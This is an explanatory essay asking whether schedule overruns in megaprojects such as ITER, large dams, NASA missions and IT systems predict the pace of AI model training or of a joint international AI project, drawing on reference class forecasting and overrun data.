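# Do delays in large construction projects predict the pace of AI training programs?

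## The question, and the difference between being late and being slow

Large construction projects such as tunnels, dams, power stations and research machines usually finish later than their planners promised, often by years. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also run very large projects, but most of the work in them is computation. A developer spends weeks or months training a model on many thousands of specialised chips, tests the result, and then trains a new or improved one. But the chips sit in data centers, which have to be built. Past construction delays might therefore help to forecast the pace of AI development as a whole, or only how quickly data centers are built and connected to power.

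The question matters for proposals that several governments should develop advanced AI together. One version goes by the name "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it as an international scientific megaproject and names two further models besides CERN: the International Space Station and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that 35 countries are building in southern France. (A megaproject, on the usual definition, costs more than a billion dollars and involves a high level of innovation and complexity.) Doubts about how fast such a project could move often rest on an argument in three steps:

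1. Big joint construction projects finish years late.
2. A joint AI project would be big and joint.
3. So a joint AI project would be slow.

There is good evidence for the opening premise as it applies to big projects. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) wrote in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* that large infrastructure projects across the globe "almost invariably arrive late". Far fewer cases support the premise for joint projects. ITER is the obvious one, but it is hard to interpret because the difficulty of fusion may explain both why so many countries had to share the cost and why the machine is late. In that case, the sharing need not have caused the delay.

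The comparison in step 2 could also fail, because an AI project might be as large as a dam and have as many owners as ITER without sharing whatever makes dams and ITER late. The premises are also about lateness, while the conclusion is about slowness, and a project can be late without being slow. Whether it is slow depends on what it is compared with. If the alternative to a joint project is a set of private companies that also wait for data centers, construction delays count against the joint project only to the extent that its buildings would be later than theirs.

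### Duration, slip and pace

Duration is the time a job takes. Slip is how far its finish date falls behind a stated plan, in months or years. Pace is the progress a project or field makes per year, regardless of any plan. Schedule overrun combines duration and slip. It is the actual duration minus the planned duration, as a share of the planned duration.

Schedule overrun and slip can rank the same two jobs in opposite order. Suppose one job is planned for 4 months and takes 10, while another is planned for 10 years and takes 13. The short job has the larger overrun, 150% against 30%, but the long job has the larger slip, 3 years against 6 months. Two real cases differ far more in slip than in overrun. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors report that psychology students in one set of experiments took 55 days on average to finish their theses, 22 days longer than they had predicted, which is an overrun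 of about 67%. Builders began the Sydney Opera House in 1959 and it opened in 1973, ten years after the planned date, so a job planned for roughly four years took fourteen, an overrun of about 250%. Applying that percentage to a task of a few weeks would give a slip of weeks, but it would be absurd to expect the same task to finish ten years late.

Suppose one developer plans a new model every 6 months but always takes 9, while another plans one every 18 months and always delivers on time. In three years, the first releases four models and the second releases two. If each release brings the same improvement, the developer that is always late has twice the pace of the punctual one.

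It also matters whether a delay happens once or recurs. A project that opens its data center a year late and then releases models at the planned pace stays a year behind schedule, but it gets no slower. A project that loses three months on every model has a slower pace for as long as the delays recur. A one-time delay can still do lasting harm, since a project meant to stay ahead of rivals may never make up the lost year. A forecaster therefore has to say which kind of delay they mean.

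Another weakness of slip is that it depends on which plan it is measured against. ITER revised its schedule in 2024, and the table below compares the dates of three milestones in the 2016 plan and the new one. The dates come from ITER (2024), World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* and Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

| Milestone | Plan of 2016 | Plan of 2024 | Slip |
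|---|---|---|---|
| First operation of the machine | 2025 | 2034 | 9 years |
| Full plasma current | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years |
| Start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the fusion fuel | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years |

The nine years in the top row partly reflect a change in what counts as a start. First operation in the old plan meant a brief, low-energy test of an incomplete machine, with four more stages of assembly to follow, while in the new plan it means a more complete machine and 27 months of research. ITER says the two schedules cannot be compared directly. The Turkish daily Sözcü, in *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, puts the delay at about 18 years against the project's earliest plan, which aimed at the mid-2010s. But World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that engineers installed the sixth of the reactor's nine vessel sections in July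 2026, almost six months ahead of the current plan. "How late is ITER?" has at least five defensible answers, none of which measures how fast fusion research advances.

### How developers make a frontier model

The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given date and the developers that build them. Researchers begin work on a new frontier model by training many small models to compare designs, data mixtures and settings before they commit a large budget to one choice. Meanwhile, other teams collect, clean and filter the text, images and other material the model will learn from.

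Pretraining comes next and is the largest single computation in most projects. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and each time it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numerical strengths of the connections inside it). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A training run is one continuous computation of this kind. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, so that after a fault they can restart from the last copy instead of starting over.

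Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but unreliable behaviour. Developers then refine it in post-training. Much of this work is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. People may judge the outputs, or automatic checks may do so where answers can be verified, as in mathematics and programming. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, so post-training has no fixed length. A team under pressure can stop earlier with a weaker model, and a team that dislikes its test results can continue. A release date therefore reflects the standard a company sets as much as how the work went.

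After that, developers connect the model to other software, such as filters for harmful content and web search tools, and release it to customers or use it internally. They can keep updating a released model with further training without repeating pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger. One long pretraining run can thus support several releases, and the interval between releases may be much shorter than the time needed to build a model from scratch.

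A data center supplies the computing capacity, or compute, for all of this. It is a building full of chips, with electricity, cooling, and a network fast enough for thousands of chips to work on a single model. The same data center can serve this year's experiments, next year's pretraining and paying users' requests. Some developers train on their own compute and others use specialised providers, so a company with no construction project of its own may still depend on someone else's.

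### Reference class forecasting

The formal method for learning from other people's delays is reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from the recorded outcomes of similar finished projects. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found in the 1970s that errors of judgement are often systematic and that experts make them too. One such error is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take and what it will cost, even when one knows that most similar tasks ran over. People make this error because they take an inside view, in which they imagine each step of their plan going reasonably well and add up the times. The remedy is to take an outside view, which means ignoring the steps and looking at how long similar projects took other people.

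Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out the method in three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a true comparison, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. This doesn't require predicting what will go wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that planners expect a job to take 4 years, that half the projects in the class overran by less than 30%, and that four fifths overran by less than 100%. The forecast is then an even chance of finishing within 5.2 years and an 80% chance of finishing within 8.

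Kahneman's own example is a team he belonged to, made up of academics and teachers writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the remaining work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable teams. He said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He also judged the present team slightly below average. The team carried on and took eight years, and schools rarely used the result. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reproduces Kahneman's account, in which he says he "idiotically" failed to act on the expert's answer. The example also shows a risk in using the method, since a class that contains only finished projects leaves out the 40% that gave up.

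The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, and the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005. Flyvbjerg's evidence in 2006 that the method beats conventional forecasting came from psychological experiments, because it had first been used in practice barely two years earlier.

The method's weak point is the choice of reference class. Kahneman called that choice "pretty obvious" in the curriculum case, but in most cases it is not. Any project has many features that place it in many classes, and the forecast changes with the class. The project-management blog Eight to Late, in *The reference class problem and its implications for project management* (2010), traces the difficulty to the philosophy of probability, where the same event can receive different probabilities depending on how one classifies it. The essay *Multitudinous outside views* argues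 that a forecaster must already have some idea of which projects are similar, so the outside view depends on an inside view from the start. Flyvbjerg concedes that the choice is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. Locatelli (2018), in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, considers the method inapplicable where designs differ radically from anything in the past, and problematic where there are too few comparable projects.

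It is hard to find a reference class for a joint AI project that is both large enough and similar enough. CERN, the Space Station and ITER are too few to give a distribution. Including all megaprojects gives enough cases but brings in dams and metro lines. A forecaster could instead add software, or the training runs of private developers. Another option is to divide the project, and compare its buildings with other buildings and its training runs with other training runs. That is more plausible, but it loses some of the outside view's appeal, because somebody has to decide how the parts fit together.

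### Should an AI program count as a construction project?

The planning fallacy is a general human tendency that also affects how people plan student theses, tax returns and holiday shopping. Flyvbjerg lists IT systems and new products among the kinds of project that have the same problems as transport projects. Germany's electronic toll for lorries was due to start in January 2003 but started in 2005, and its developers had been too optimistic about the software. An AI team that sets a release date can make the same error. Its belief that AI is different is weak evidence, because nearly every team believes that about its own project. Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view helps most with work that an organisation has never attempted before, so it should suit a new international AI body.

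There are physical grounds for the comparison too. A CERN-like body for AI would need its own technical infrastructure, which Chatham House, the London policy institute, says could include data centers, high-performance computing and networks. Locatelli holds that the larger a project, the likelier it is to run late. Shared control may add to the trouble, and even a tentative supporter of an international project, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, names bureaucracy among his hesitations. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.)

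A tunnel, however, carries no traffic until the last metre is open, while developers train models again and again, on similar equipment and with many of the same people. Their own past runs soon become a closer comparison for the next run than any dam could be. They can go back to a checkpoint, release a weaker model on the planned date, or improve an old one while the new one is in training. They may be able to rent the compute instead of building it. The joint project also might not resemble ITER. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage notes that "CERN for AI" could refer to various things and mentions Intelsat, the satellite communications organisation, as another analogy. Pooling could even speed up the work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* weighs the gain from combining the West's compute against the slowdown from bureaucracy and finds it unclear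 which is larger.

Much of this disagreement is about why construction is late. Locatelli reads Flyvbjerg as treating the particular features of each megaproject as more or less irrelevant, and as attributing overruns to optimistic planners and to promoters who understate costs to win approval. If that is right, the construction record should carry over to any organisation that makes plans and competes for money, including AI developers. Peter Love, who studies megaprojects at Curtin University in Australia, and his colleagues reply that optimism and misrepresentation cannot by themselves explain the cost overruns of transport projects. They look instead to the scope of the work, how organisations handle information and risk, and how several causes act together. If they are right, one has to check which of these causes also apply to training runs.

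## How one-off construction projects fall behind

Planners of a one-off project have no earlier copy to time, so they estimate each task separately. Because the tasks depend on one another, one wrong estimate can move many later dates. ITER is a useful case because its engineers have published detailed accounts of what went wrong and when. It is a tokamak, a reactor in which magnets hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, inside a ring-shaped steel chamber. The chamber, called the vacuum vessel, will be about 19 metres across. South Korean factories made four of its nine sectors, and European factories made the other five. On site, workers join each sector to two magnet coils and a set of thermal shield panels, which keep heat away from the very cold magnets. A crane then lowers the finished module into a pit.

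### Unfinished designs and unfamiliar parts

Planners normally commit to a finish date when funders approve a project, and engineers may still be settling the details years later. A design change costs little while it affects only drawings, but much more once factories have made parts to the old design. ITER had this problem in 2024, when it changed the armour on its first wall, the layer facing the plasma, from beryllium to tungsten. It did so partly because beryllium is toxic and later reactors are expected to use tungsten. Factories had already finished more than half of the blocks on which the wall panels sit, so engineers have to adjust the thickness of the new panels to fit them. Barabaschi (2025), ITER's director-general, calls this "a delicate balance to design, qualify, and manufacture simultaneously" in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*.

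Tunnel designs are often unfinished because builders don't yet fully know the ground. Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility, approved a 10.2-kilometre tunnel at Niagara in 2004 and planned to finish it in late 2009. It added 36 weeks of spare time to the tunnelling contract, which was supposed to make it 90% certain of meeting its targets. But the rock was worse than expected, and the boring machine advanced 6.06 metres a day instead of 14.55. Over the whole tunnel, that adds about 980 days, or 32 months. The tunnel was 42 months late (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019, *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*), so slow boring could account for about three quarters of the delay.

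First-of-a-kind parts cause a similar problem because no factory has a record of making them. Some of ITER's magnets needed wire made of a niobium-tin compound. World production had been about 15 tonnes a year, and ITER needed several hundred. Nine suppliers made almost 700 tonnes in about eight years. Genova 24's *Fusion For Energy, l'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di Iter* (2026) reports that Europe's five vacuum vessel sectors took 16 years. The manufacturers delivered all five within the last two years, so most of the time passed before the first sector was ready.

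### Why assembly waits for the latest part

The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that sets a project's earliest finish date. A one-month delay on this path delays the whole project by a month, unless somebody speeds up a later task or changes the order of work. Other tasks can run late without delaying the project. If painters fall a month behind in a building that has no power yet, for example, they may still finish before the electricians do.

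ITER's critical path runs through its nine modules. Workers can start welding the ring only when all nine sectors are in the pit, according to ITER's *Sector #3 completed in Europe*. The modules also share equipment, including two large frames in the assembly hall, and crews must remove module 9 from its frame before they can put the last sector there. In ITER's *Aiming for three times as fast*, head of construction Sergio Orlandi calls the overhead crane the real bottleneck in the first module's assembly and mentions days wasted on approving documents.

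Final assembly is especially vulnerable, because it needs every part. Suppose an assembly needs 20 parts, and each has an independent 10% chance of arriving a year late. Each part then has a 90% chance of being on time, and the chance that all 20 are on time is

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 (20 times) = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

So there is an 88% chance that assembly starts a year late, although each supplier is punctual nine times out of ten. If one part is late, the other nineteen wait in storage. On average, a part arrives about five weeks late, but assembly starts about ten and a half months late. To give assembly a 90% chance of starting on time, each supplier would have to be punctual about 99.5% of the time.

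Real delays also vary in length. Suppose each of the 20 parts is three months late on average, with many short delays and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The latest part is then on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6 times as late as a typical part's three-month average, so the assembly starts nearly 11 months late on average. With 40 such parts, the average delay is about 13 months. Each extra part adds delay, but less than the one before.

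These calculations change if the delays share a cause. If a single event with a 10% chance would make all 20 parts late, and nothing else could go wrong, the assembly has a 90% chance of starting on time. Most projects face both shared and separate risks. With a 5% chance of an event that delays every part, and a separate 5% chance of delay for each part, each part is still late about 10% of the time, but the chance that all 20 arrive on time is about 34%.

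If each supplier's record stays the same, shared causes make a delay less likely but harder to work around. Managers can often do other work first when one part is late, but they have little else to do when 20 are late. The pandemic was a shared cause of delay for ITER because it closed some supplier factories, reduced suppliers' workforces, and slowed shipping and quality inspections. A common design or manufacturing method can also delay many parts at once, because a fault in one part suggests that the others have it too.

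### Faults that engineers find after installation

The later engineers find a fault, the more finished work is in the way of repairing it. In November 2021, helium tests revealed leaks in a piece of ITER's thermal shield that had reached the site a year and a half earlier. ITER's *Key components to be repaired* traces the leaks to how the manufacturer attached the cooling pipes. Workers had cleaned the panels with hydrochloric acid before silver-plating them, which left chlorine residue in tiny pockets near the welds. Bending and welding had also left the pipes under stress. Together, the chlorine and the stress slowly produced cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep, enough to go through the pipe wall.

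At first, the fault could have been local. Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues report in *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues* that all the leaks were in one group of pipes about a kilometre long, with none in the other 23 kilometres or so. In May 2022, assembly teams lowered the first finished module into the pit. In September, engineers found cracks in the other pipes too, most of them less than 0.3 millimetres deep. Because all the pipes had the same design, ITER decided to assume that any of them might eventually leak. Nobody could reach the shield between the vessel and the magnets once the machine was complete.

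Meanwhile, engineers had found a second fault. Each vessel sector consists of four segments, and welding these together had distorted the edges where neighbouring sectors would later meet. Automatic welding machines need very regular edges. To save time, the engineers first considered repairing the edges in the pit, but there was little room to work and the repair tools might have hit the thermal shield. Since the shield had to come out anyway, they removed the whole module. Noh and colleagues say that the project team expected this to delay the work by about three years and accepted the delay to avoid larger risks later.

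The removal took place in July 2023. Lifting the module out took four days and taking it apart took about six months. The repairs then ran into problems of their own:

- The misshapen edges needed extra metal, and ITER's *A clear picture is emerging* put the amount at about 400 kilograms for the worst of the first three sectors. The sectors were too big to send to a factory for machining, so engineers developed portable milling machines that they could clamp onto them.
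- Some shield panels developed new corrosion after standing in a humid port on their way to the repair company. Engineers found that the silver coating was too thin, removed it, and polished the bare steel instead.
- Nobody knew whether panels would keep their shape when workers welded on new pipes. The project therefore ordered replacements for two shield segments while it repaired two others, because new material could take a year or more to arrive.

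Part of another shield, around the base of the machine, was already in the pit and too hard to remove, so engineers chose to disconnect its pipes, leave them in place and attach new ones. Where a fault allows such a bypass, it can take much less time than dismantling.

Module assembly restarted in September 2024, and by June 2025 two repaired modules were in the pit, about three years after the first one originally went in. Crews finished repairing the shields in July 2026 and the vessel edges that September. ITER has since built a facility for testing selected magnets at their working temperature before installation. Cooling a magnet takes two weeks, testing it with current takes three, and warming it takes another two. Those seven weeks are worthwhile if the test can reveal a fault that could otherwise lead to three years of dismantling and repair, and if the magnet isn't holding up other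 work.

### How much of ITER's slip came from the defects

The two defects cannot explain all of ITER's delay. The project's first three dates for first plasma were 2018, November 2019 and December 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The project accepted in October 2020 that it would miss the 2025 date, a year before anyone found a leak. Barabaschi told the news agency AFP that the date "wasn't realistic in the first place" (*International fusion energy project faces delays, says chief*, 2023). ITER lists the pandemic, difficult first-of-a-kind components, quality problems and optimistic planning as causes of the slip, but does not say how many years each one added.

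Part of the nine-year slip in first operation was also a choice. The old plan was to start in 2025 by testing an incomplete machine, because planners knew that some components would arrive later, including the shield blocks and the divertor, which absorbs heat at the bottom of the vessel. By 2024 the start was going to be late anyway, and many of the missing parts would be available in time, so it made sense to install them first. This is why later milestones slipped less. The first deuterium-deuterium fusion experiments are still due in 2035, about when the old plan had them. The 2024 plan schedules the closing of the cryostat, the outer container that keeps the magnets cold, for 2033, and ITER's main goal, producing ten times as much fusion power as the heating systems put into the plasma, for 2044.

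ITER's current work is going faster than planned. ITER (2026) expects to install the last of the nine modules in mid-2027 instead of December 2027. The final vessel sector reached the site on 2 October 2026, according to OKDiario's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026). The first module took 18 months to assemble and install, and the next two took about seven months each, which shows how much of the time on a first attempt can go to learning the job. But planners wrote the current schedule after the defects were found, and much difficult work remains. One welding programme, which includes the flexible joints around the vessel, lasts five years, according to ITER's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026).

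### Paying for people and loans while work waits

Delays cost money because managers cannot dismiss specialists every time a part is late, and lenders charge interest even when work stops. Suppose a project has €4 billion of debt at 5% interest and 1,000 employees at an average cost of €100,000 a year. A one-year delay then costs €200 million in interest and €100 million in pay, not counting repairs. If that exceeds the approved budget, managers may have to ask for more money, and work can slow down again while funders decide.

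ITER's 2024 revision added €5 billion to its estimated cost of €20 billion, according to The Next Web's *World's largest fusion reactor hit by more delays and spiralling costs* (2024). Delay accounts for only part of the increase, because the new plan also includes more testing and more heating equipment.

Cost pressure can also lead managers to take shortcuts. A manager who is paying an idle crew has a reason to install a part before its tests are complete. If the part is faulty, a delay of weeks may become one of years. There is no evidence that this happened with ITER's first module, although the module went into the pit while engineers were still investigating the leaks.

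### What predicted late dams

A single project cannot show how common these problems are. *Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014), the best-known study of one type of construction, covers 245 large dams built in 65 countries between 1934 and 2007. The 239 dams with usable schedule data took an average of 8.6 years from the decision to build to full commercial operation.

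Eight out of ten dams were late. The average schedule overrun was 44%, or 2.3 years, and the median was 27%, or 1.7 years. The average is higher than the median because the distribution has a fat tail, meaning extreme overruns are common enough to dominate the average. Cost overruns had an even fatter tail, with an average of 96% and a median of 27%. Planners' estimates didn't improve over the decades. Flyvbjerg and Budzier later enlarged the sample to 274 hydroelectric dams and got nearly the same result, an average schedule overrun of 42% and a median of 27%. The worst schedule overrun was 402%.

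Ansar and colleagues also looked for features that predicted the overruns. Dams with longer walls had larger overruns, but those with more generating capacity had smaller ones, so size did not have a simple effect. Richer countries had smaller overruns, and democracies had larger ones, especially in South Asia. By their estimate, a dam that would otherwise overrun by the median 27% would overrun by about 53% in a democracy outside South Asia. Democracies promised earlier completion dates but did not take longer to build comparable dams, so their larger overruns reflect optimistic plans more than slow work.

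The study's 36 candidate variables covered such things as size, cost, timing, contracts and the host country. None measured how complete the design was, how many parts were new or how many tasks lay on the critical path, so the study cannot show how much each of those three factors matters.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier consider such causes secondary, in line with Flyvbjerg's view that overruns come from optimism and the wish to win approval. They argue that honest errors would fall on both sides of the estimate and shrink as planners gained experience, and neither has happened.

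The 20-part example weakens the first half of this argument. Planners could estimate every part without bias and still be late 88% of the time if they used each part's most likely arrival date and overlooked how the risks combine. So a large share of late projects doesn't prove that planners were too optimistic about the individual tasks. The lack of improvement over 60 years is better evidence for Flyvbjerg and Budzier, because planners who kept missing their dates could have started adding more time. Both explanations may be right. Bias can explain why the promised date was too early, and the physical causes can explain why the work took as long as it did, but only the physical causes affect how soon the dam produces power.

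### A checklist of conditions for long slips

Unfinished designs and unfamiliar parts create faults. A fault leads to a slip of years when other work cannot go on without the faulty part and when repairing it means taking finished work apart. Flyvbjerg and Budzier also found that extreme overruns typically come from several adverse events at once and not from a single catastrophe. A project that meets most of the following conditions is therefore at much greater risk of a long slip than one that meets one or two:

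1. Factories or builders start work before engineers have settled the design, so a later change can affect things they have already made.
2. The project depends on parts, materials or ground conditions that nobody has dealt with before at the same scale.
3. Most tasks lie on one chain, or wait for the same crane, tool or specialist crew.
4. Nothing useful works until every part is in place, and planners cannot start with fewer parts or substitute others.
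5. Many parts share a design, a supplier or a transport route, so a single fault or event can delay all of them.
6. Engineers can find serious faults only after installation, and cannot go back to an earlier state without dismantling finished work.
7. Staff and loans cost a lot while the work is waiting.
8. The people who set the finish date benefit from promising an early one, and have no record of similar work to correct them.

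## Repeated projects and software projects in the overrun records

Dams and fusion reactors are physical objects, and engineers usually design each one for a single site. Their records therefore cannot show whether such projects run late because the work is physical or because nobody has done the same job before. Solar farms and software projects separate the two explanations. A solar farm is physical but consists of one panel repeated thousands of times, while a new computer system for a health service has few physical parts but is the first of its exact kind. Solar farms should run late more than software projects if physical work causes delay, and less if novelty does.

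Under both explanations, AI training seems less prone to delay than dam building, because a training run is computation and developers do it repeatedly. An AI project that builds a single unusual system would still be prone to delay if novelty is a cause, but not if physical work is the only cause.

### Cost overruns in 23 kinds of project

Flyvbjerg's team began with 258 transport projects and now has records of more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the costs of 11,011 of them. It divides each project's actual cost, adjusted for inflation, by the owner's estimate at the final investment decision, when the owner commits to building. The table shows 13 of the 23 kinds of project.

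| Kind of project | Number of projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Tunnels | 69 | 36% | 28% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| Information technology (IT) | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
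| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Whether a project is physical is a poor predictor of its overrun. Of the 23 kinds of project, those with the smallest and largest average overruns are both physical, and IT has the fifth-highest average.

The team also collected schedule data, but the 2026 paper covers only cost. Some schedule figures appear in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner. Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* reproduces long passages from the book. Nuclear plants take 65% longer than planned on average, and only 8.5% of the projects in the database meet both their budget and deadline.

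Researchers at Boston University collected their own data on 662 energy projects in 83 countries. The average project cost 40% more than planned and finished almost two years late, according to AEA's *Investment risk highest for nuclear power, lowest for solar*. Nuclear plants had the longest delays. Balkan Green Energy News reported that solar farms and transmission lines often finished early or under budget.

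### How repetition shortens a job

Flyvbjerg explains these differences by modularity. Builders make a modular project by repeating a standard unit, or module, many times. The parts of a module depend heavily on one another but little on the parts of other modules. For example, builders combine solar cells into panels, panels into arrays and arrays into farms, following the same rules at every level. The opposite is a bespoke project, which engineers tailor to one place and purpose.

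Building with modules removes several causes of long construction delays. A fault usually stays inside one unit, which workers can replace without taking the rest apart. A half-built solar farm can already sell electricity, whereas a nuclear plant earns nothing until it is complete. Planners can also base their schedules on how long earlier units took to install, so they guess less.

Crews also get faster with repetition. In the 1930s, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that each doubling of aircraft production cut the labour needed for one more aircraft by 20%. At that rate, if the first unit takes 100 days, the second takes 80, the fourth 64, the eighth 51 and the sixteenth 41. Other industries typically save 5% to 30% per doubling. Much of the gain comes early, so even a project with a handful of identical units benefits. ITER's crews improved faster than Wright's rule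 predicts, cutting the time per module from 18 months to about seven.

Shorter projects are also exposed to fewer shocks. In an article from Saïd Business School, Flyvbjerg calculates that if a major pandemic occurs once a century, a project that lasts 10 to 15 years has a 10–15% chance of encountering one, while a three-year project has a 3% chance. He contrasts the custom-designed Channel Tunnel with the Madrid Metro extension, which used a modular design for every station and beat industry averages for both cost and completion time. So a tunnel project can also gain from repetition if its planners look for parts to repeat.

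Building many of something is not repetition if each one is different. Engineers usually design a nuclear plant for its particular site, and the technology changes from one plant to the next. Nuclear power has generally had what Flyvbjerg calls negative learning, in which the cost per unit rises as builders complete more plants. This has happened even in China, which builds more nuclear plants than any other country. Flyvbjerg once advised a company to copy its previous nuclear plant exactly, although that plant had not been a great success, because even one repetition would help. Frontier training runs lie somewhere between solar farms and nuclear plants, because the procedure stays much the same but developers change the model's design, the data and often the number of chips.

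To test the theory, Flyvbjerg and colleagues classed solar power, transmission, wind power and pipelines as modular and grouped the other 19 project types together. Modular projects ran 12% over budget on average, while the others ran 54% over. About 8% of the modular projects and 19% of the others went more than 50% over budget.

The advantage of modularity may be smaller than this gap suggests. There is no accepted way to measure modularity, so the researchers used their judgement, and the four kinds of project they chose as modular are the four with the smallest average overruns. Pipelines make up 71% of the modular group and ran 14% over budget, but roads, which the researchers put in the other group, ran 15% over. IT accounts for just over half of that other group, and without it the group's average overrun falls from 54% to about 33%.

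Project size, rather than repetition, might explain the differences in cost overruns. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* reports average capacities of 1,865 megawatts for hydroelectric projects and 987 for nuclear plants, but only 35 for wind and 39 for solar. The hydroelectric and nuclear projects also had larger and more frequent cost overruns. Modular projects can be small because even a few units are useful, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of repetition.

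### NASA and SpaceX

*How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) compares the American space agency NASA with SpaceX, a private rocket company that does similar work in a different way. The sample has 181 NASA missions from 1963 to 2019 and 22 SpaceX missions from 2002 to 2021. The paper treats NASA's missions as large one-off projects. SpaceX flies the same families of rockets and engines repeatedly and improves them between flights. Its first three launches, between 2006 and 2008, all failed, and the fourth reached orbit.

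| | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from decision or contract to first successful launch | 82 months | 49 months |
| Average cost overrun | 90% | 1% |
| Average schedule overrun | 57% | 40% |
| Median schedule overrun | 35% | 29% |
| Missions that were late | 9 in 10 | 10 in 10 |

The differences in duration and cost are statistically significant, but the difference in schedule overrun is not, possibly because only 15 of the SpaceX missions have schedule data. SpaceX promises a mission in about three years and takes about four, while NASA promises one in about four years and takes six or seven. Ansar and Flyvbjerg attribute SpaceX's lateness mainly to its founder, Elon Musk, setting optimistic dates as a strategy to motivate his staff and attract customers and investors.

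SpaceX is thus a real example of an organisation that is always late but not slow. Repetition seems to have shortened the work without making the promises much more accurate, perhaps because managers who know their team is getting faster also make more ambitious promises.

The cost comparison is less reliable than the duration comparison. Ansar and Flyvbjerg measured NASA's overruns against the budget at the final investment decision, but they had to measure SpaceX's against the price in the customer's contract, which is usually set when less is uncertain. NASA also moved to fixed-price contracts for some of this work. The supplier absorbs any extra cost under these contracts, so the customer's bill may not show an overrun. The researchers acknowledge that the different baselines favour SpaceX but argue that the gap is far too large to be an accounting effect. NASA verified that SpaceX spent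 about $390 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket, and estimated that the same work would have cost NASA between $1.7 billion and $4 billion.

Comparing NASA with SpaceX also can't isolate the effect of repetition. They differ in ownership and the kinds of mission they fly, and SpaceX started four decades later with better technology. NASA's one-off Apollo programme was also fast, taking about seven years from President Kennedy's announcement to its first crewed flight, at a time when NASA's annual budget passed $40 billion in 2020 dollars. Enough money and political will can make a one-off project quick, though NASA could not afford to continue the Moon landings after 1972.

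### The few software projects that go badly wrong

Software is the better test of whether physical work is to blame. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected records of 5,392 IT projects that companies and US federal agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. For 4,677 of them, the researchers had both the estimated and the actual cost. The median project finished on budget, and overruns were about as common as underruns. But the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a minority went extremely wrong. In 495 projects, about 11% of the total, the cost was more than double the estimate. (The paper gives this share as 26.5%, which would fit if the researchers counted only projects that went over budget.)

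Above that point, the overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which outcomes become rarer by a fixed factor, here about 2.5, each time their size doubles. The fitted curve implies that, of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, about 41% cost more than four times the estimate and 16% more than eight times. Such results would be extremely rare under a normal distribution, or bell curve. The worst case was a small workflow project that had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000. Such an overrun is easier to reach from a tiny budget, but the researchers found similar tails among small, medium and large projects.

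Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* summarises a later analysis of 5,360 IT projects, the same number as in the table above. About 41% went over budget, and the 18% that were more than 50% over had an average overrun of 453%. The average for all IT projects was 73%, so the other 82% must have averaged about 12% under budget. This makes it hard for a company to learn the risk of a large overrun from its own projects. If each project has an 18% chance of running more than 50% over budget, a company that runs five independent projects has a 37% chance of seeing no overrun that large.

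*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* finds that the cost overruns of IT projects have a fatter tail than those of any other kind of project. This qualifies the theory of modular projects, because IT projects make up more than half of the non-modular group and probably account for much of its extreme risk.

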